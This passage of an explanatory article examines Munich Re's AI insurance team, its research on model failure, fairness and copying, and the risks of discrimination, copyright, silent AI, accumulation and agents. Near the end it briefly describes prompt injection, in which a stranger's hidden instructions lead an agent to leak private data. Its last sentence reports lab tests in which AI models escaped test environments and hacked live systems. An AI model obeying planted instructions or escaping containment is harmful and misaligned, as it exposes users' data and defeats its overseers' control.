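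### The team's other research

Munich Re lists seven research projects by the team. Berger co-wrote two of the resulting papers, the one from 2023 and one on fairness.

*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) adapts the inverse method to models that choose between categories. The original version would be far too cautious here, so the paper uses the smallest conformal set that contains the model's answer, instead of the largest set that contains nothing else. On five image datasets, Ghandwani and colleagues compared the method with several ways of correcting a model's own confidence scores. It generally did best on the three datasets with fewer categories, while histogram binning, a simpler method, did best on the other two. The conformal estimates were conservative throughout, but Ghandwani and colleagues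 write that they cannot yet prove this will always be the case.

In his interview with Munich Re, von Gablenz goes further and says that conformal prediction can "statistically bound" the failure probability of such classifiers. The experiments support this in practice, but no theorem proves it. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of counting the errors on the labeled images used for calibration. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much an insurer gains from the more complicated methods when the data are stable.

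On its FAQ page, Munich Re cites the regression and classification papers and says the team can price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time. The papers estimate failure probabilities but do not calculate premiums. Bärnreuther said in October 2025 that the team still examined every case individually, which suggests that automatic pricing was not yet its normal practice.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied whether different models make the same mistakes, which matters to an insurer with many clients. When three kinds of model were trained on the same data to predict Californian house prices, their errors had correlations above 0.7, which the researchers count as strong. They also adapted a series of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to several tasks. Foundation models with higher error rates on one task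 tended to have higher error rates on similar tasks. This suggests that a weak foundation model will be weak in many applications. The comparison does not measure whether these applications would fail in the same month, which an insurer also needs to know.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025), which Berger co-wrote, deals with predictions that depend on a protected attribute such as race. Its method scores each possible answer twice, once for the person as they are and once as they would be if the attribute were different, then combines the scores so that the person gets the same interval either way. In a test that predicted law students' first-year grades, the standard intervals for the two versions of a student differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The new method reduced this difference to 0, kept coverage at 90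 percent and made the intervals about 9 percent longer.

This requires a causal model of how race affects a student's other data. When the researchers added noise to its results, the difference rose to 0.029, which is still small. The predicted grade does not change, however, so a law school that used only that grade and ignored the interval would treat students as unequally as before.

Two papers that Berger did not co-write estimate how often image generators copy protected material. For *Safer Prompts* (2025), Reißinger, Li and colleagues generated 5,025 images with each of four prompting methods. With plain prompts, 41.4 percent of the images were very similar to a training image, compared with 9.6 percent when the prompt gave step-by-step instructions to be original. The 41.4 percent is far above the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers used only the 67 captions, out of 5,000,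 that had already produced a near-copy. An insurer that based its prices on that figure would charge ordinary users far too much.

In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), Sarna, Li and von Gablenz asked three image models for pictures of 50 comic characters and had people judge the results. Telling the models to create something original reduced infringement by 85 percent in Stable Diffusion 2, but by only 8 percent in Stable Diffusion 3. A safeguard that makes one model much cheaper to insure may have little effect on its successor, so the insurer has to test it again on each new model.

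## Discrimination, copyright, unclear policies and shared models

A model can be accurate overall and still expose its user to lawsuits, for example if it treats one group worse than another. In 2024 Berger told Risk & Insurance that his team was working with clients on cover for discrimination and copyright infringement. He made most of his statements on these subjects while promoting a product he called a growth area, so it helps to compare them with what lawyers, researchers and competing insurers have found.

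### Discrimination as an error rate

Berger gave Willard the example of a bank that uses a model to set credit card limits. He said other insurance policies would not cover the bank if the model discriminated between applicants. His team's solution is to choose a fairness metric, which measures how differently a model treats groups of people, and count a bad result on it as an error. The team can then estimate and price the risk with the methods it already uses for missed fraud.

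The result depends heavily on the fairness metric. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for a high credit limit, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly gives the high limit to 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B. Both groups have an error rate of zero, but their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, so a policy that compares approval rates with a threshold of 10 points would pay. The bank could close the gap by approving 700 people in each group, but it would then refuse 100 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 100 in group B who would not. Munich Re concedes in *Insuring Generative AI* that fairness metrics are mutually exclusive.

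Berger did not say who chooses the metric. In ordinary error cover the insurer and the client agree on it, and they probably would here too. But the applicants who might sue have no part in that agreement, and it does not bind a court. According to the same white paper, the mathematical definitions of bias differ from the tests that courts apply. A court could therefore find that the bank discriminated even though the metric stayed within its agreed range, and a policy tied only to the metric would pay nothing. A policy tied to the court's decision would avoid this problem, but Munich Re would have to predict how courts will rule, which it cannot learn from test data.

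A good score is unlikely to protect the bank in court either. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* quotes the head of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who said that an employer can be liable even if the vendor wrongly judged its tool to be fair. The paper also mentions a tutoring company that paid $365,000 to settle a case over a hiring model that discriminated against older applicants.

Berger argued in an interview with Emerj that AI makes discrimination more systematic. People who decide case by case also discriminate, but a biased model can disadvantage everyone in a group, and can do so at several companies if they share the model. This makes the risk harder to insure. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination and drift meet all six of their conditions for insurability. They consider bias insurable only with additional controls, because they doubt that insurers can assess it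 well, that losses are independent and that premiums would be affordable.

### Copyright and the condition for cover

Berger told Risk & Insurance that generative AI raises two copyright questions. Developers may infringe copyright by training on protected works, and a model may produce something too close to one of those works. He told Willard that Munich Re can insure generated output only if the model has been modified with statistical techniques that let the team estimate, with high confidence, how likely a close copy is.

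Without such a modification, the team could still generate a sample of images and count the copies, as it did in its research on prompts. But users can type almost anything, and testers can only compare the output with works they think of. A limit built into the model would also apply to prompts that nobody had tested.

*Insuring Generative AI* describes one such technique, near-access-freeness. It compares the model with a "safe" version trained without the protected work. In the usual definition, the probability of any output y in response to a prompt x must satisfy:

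p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × p_safe(y | x)

A small k means that access to the work made little difference. Suppose the safe version would produce a near-copy of a comic character by coincidence once in a million images, and k is 3. The insured model would then produce at most eight near-copies in a million images. The insurer then knows the maximum frequency but still has to estimate the cost of each copy. The white paper cites US statutory damages of up to 150,000 dollars for each instance of wilful infringement.

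The condition excludes many potential clients. A company that rents access to another company's model usually cannot retrain it, so it depends on the vendor to make the change. As with fairness, there is also a legal difficulty. Munich Re writes that it is uncertain which similarity measures to use and how they will hold up in court.

A limit on copying also does not help a developer who trained on works without permission. In 2024 Munich Re found that most copyright cases against AI models were about training. By the middle of 2026, AI developers faced 115 intellectual property suits from artists and media companies, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). The cover Berger described is therefore more useful to a company that publishes generated images than to the model's developer.

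### Silent AI and the two responses to it

Silent AI is AI risk that an existing insurance policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. The name comes from "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017, insurers faced claims under policies they had written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required insurers to state in their property contracts whether they covered cyber losses.

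Leung and colleagues argue that silent AI is harder to resolve than silent cyber. With silent cyber, the question is usually whether a cyber event is part of some other loss. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or part of the background. If a lawyer submits a brief with court decisions that a chatbot invented, the insurer could treat this as professional negligence or as an AI error.

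According to Urosevic, Berger said at the Canadian conference in 2025 that insurers now have to work out how much AI risk they already cover and how much they want to cover. He said some insurers were adding AI exclusions to general liability policies and to the umbrella and excess policies that extend them, while others were selling dedicated AI policies. In 2024 he had suggested to Willard that the industry might offer one bundled product that clearly covers certain liabilities from the use of AI.

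Since then, exclusions have spread quickly in the United States. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to state regulators to use these forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 AI threats that it applies to.

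Erin Kenneally, whose company provides evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). In Britain, however, some insurers are moving toward explicit cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. As of September, most insurers still had not addressed AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Most carriers are silent on AI*. This is compatible with the rush of applications to use exclusions, because an insurer with permission may not yet have added one to its policies.

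Exclusions will not remove all the uncertainty either. ISO's definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a credit model that returns a single number may not. It is also unclear whether an injury from a collapsed ladder "arises out of" generative AI if the engineer who designed the ladder asked a chatbot for advice. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over such questions.

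The exclusions help Berger's former team by giving companies a reason to look for separate AI insurance. But a policy that pays by the error rate would not replace the cover they remove. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the company needs cover for that person's claim, whether or not the chatbot met its accuracy target. Berger's bundled product might have provided that cover. Instead, Leung and colleagues find that insurers are specializing, with Munich Re mainly in performance and drift and others in hallucination, copyright or deepfakes. From public descriptions, the researchers count 12 threats that aiSure covers, compared with 44 for a policy from the start-up AIUC. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling separate AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026.

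### One fault, many claims

Berger's greatest concern about shared models is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses for many clients at once. Many companies build their applications on the same few foundation models. He told Willard that if such a model tends to copy protected images, that risk carries over to the applications built on it. The same is true of a bias or a blind spot.

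Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 2 percent chance of making one claim in a given year. The table compares the outcomes when their claims are independent and when a single shared fault causes all of them.

| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 14 |
| Chance of a year without claims | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 100 claims in a year | practically zero | 2% |

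If each claim costs 1 million euros and the insurer collects 3 million a year in premiums, its average annual profit before expenses is 1 million in both cases. But with a shared fault, one bad year costs the insurer 33 years of premiums.

Adding clients would not reduce the relative risk from a shared fault. With 10,000 independent clients, the standard deviation falls from 70 percent of the average to 7 percent because of the law of large numbers. With a shared fault, it stays at 700 percent, and the bad year brings 10,000 claims. Berger's remark that the law of large numbers does not hold is most clearly true in this case.

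The insurer could easily overlook the problem, because testing each client's model separately would show the same 2 percent risk in both cases. Past claims might not reveal it either. With a shared fault, there is an 82 percent chance of ten years without a claim, and the business would look excellent during that time.

In the Emerj interview, Berger advised companies to use small models built for one task, which are easier to test, and to vary the foundation models behind similar applications, even if one of them is slightly weaker. He cited a 2023 update to GPT-4 after which error rates on certain tasks rose from below 5 percent to over 90 percent. If half of the 100 clients used a second model with unrelated faults, the chance of a bad year would roughly double to 4 percent, but a bad year would almost always bring 50 claims instead of 100. The faults may be related, however, since the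 team's own research found that different models trained on the same data make similar errors.

Leung and colleagues consider what aiSure, as publicly described, can do about accumulation. Premiums rise with the volume of use, a limit on each guarantee caps the loss from one customer, and regular reports can reveal a cluster of failures early. In the example, a limit of 1 million euros per client caps the bad year at 100 million but does not make that year less likely. Reports help when performance declines over months, but much less when an update breaks the model overnight.

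The paper concludes that these features do not solve the problem for the whole market, and that no product it examined covers such accumulation across insurers. Reinsurance pools, bonds that pass the risk to investors, or a government guarantee might eventually cover it. Leung and colleagues expect insurers first to set lower limits for losses that a shared provider causes, or to exclude those losses. That would protect the insurers, but clients would lose cover in one of the situations where they most need it.

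Munich Re is particularly exposed as a reinsurer because the same fault could cause it losses through aiSure, Mosaic's AI policies and ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Von Gablenz told Munich Re's interviewer that the team uses its research in its accumulation controls, but he did not describe those controls. In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility*, Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group says that insurers can start before they have years of claims data if they choose specific risks, set clear limits and can see where exposures accumulate. AiSure meets the first two conditions. To meet the third, Munich Re would have to know at least which foundation model and version each client depends on.

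### AI claims so far

Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that few AI losses have been confirmed so far, although AI probably plays a part in many other claims where nobody can prove it. In November 2026, the insurer said that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a reprint of the insurer's press release, reports that Allianz was nevertheless tracking claims worth millions of euros. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's center for AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg".

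He may be right, since employees often use AI tools without permission or records, and insurers file many of the resulting claims under cyber or other categories. But recorded claims would also be few if AI had caused few losses, and Allianz, like Munich Re, sells insurance against these risks.

Much of the growth is also in claims that Berger's team was not set up to insure. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Many such suits accuse executives of exaggerating what their AI can do. Allianz separates these from "direct" losses, which result from a model's own output or decision and so resemble the error risk that Berger's team insures.

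Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found none caused by model drift, the risk most closely associated with aiSure, although seven of the insurance products cover drift. This is weak evidence of how common drift is, because a bank, for example, has no reason to announce that its fraud detector has become worse. Munich Re has had claims caused by drift.

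The shortage of data counts against Berger's view that insurers need not wait for claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls loss data the foundation of any insurance market and says that insurers need it to refine prices. The two positions are compatible because Berger was talking about how insurers can start. Test data may be enough to set a first price for a fraud detector with an agreed payment per error, but they cannot show what a jury will award for discrimination or how often 100 clients will have failures at the same time.

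### Governance, regulation and agents

Berger regards AI governance as operational risk management applied to AI, according to Emerj. A company should ask where AI adds value and decide how many errors it can tolerate. A manufacturer, for instance, must decide how many good parts it is willing to throw away because a model mistakes them for defective ones. The company can then add guardrails, which are other models that filter out false or defamatory output, and follow standards such as those from NIST, a US government agency. Insurance is one option for the risk that remains.

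This advice is sensible for a company's own losses, and a company that has set its tolerance has nearly chosen the threshold for an insurance policy. The advice is less adequate when other people bear the harm. A bank may tolerate a certain rate of unfair refusals, but the people it refuses have not agreed to that rate.

In an episode that Emerj (2025) released on 15 April, Berger contrasted the European Union, which sets rules before harm occurs, with the United States, where court cases often determine what companies must do. International companies have to adapt to both, which costs money but encourages clearer thinking about risk. He did not say which approach he preferred. In 2024, he told Computer Weekly that regulation would probably lead companies toward standard practices, as had happened in cyber security.

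Berger argued that responsibility for AI errors should lie mainly with the companies that adopt AI, and potentially with its developers, not with the people affected. In a Canadian case, an airline was held liable to a passenger who had relied on a discount policy invented by its chatbot. Berger's position suits an insurer, because companies that are liable for errors have a reason to buy cover. It is also reasonable, because an airline, unlike its passengers, can test its chatbot.

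When someone at the Canadian conference asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, Berger replied, "When AI has a real-world impact, it comes with real-world risk." He said companies that want the benefits of automation have to let models make decisions for them. He again pointed to test data as a way to price AI risk.

Test data are a weaker basis for insuring agents than for insuring fraud detectors. An agent that makes an error in 1 percent of steps has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one error in a 50-step task, if the errors are independent. Some of these errors will be harmless and others very expensive, so the insurer has to test whole tasks. But an agent may take on tasks that nobody tested.

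An agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages is open to data theft, because a stranger can hide instructions in the text. How often this happens depends on the attackers, so a random sample of test cases will not reveal the rate. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance.

Berger does not discuss loss of human control over AI or society-wide catastrophes in any of the interviews and talks described here. Risk & Insurance and Computer Weekly did not ask him about either in their published interviews, so his views are unknown. Hinton reports that a later study by the insurer Allianz, from November 2026, mentions laboratory tests in which AI models escaped their test environments and hacked into live systems.
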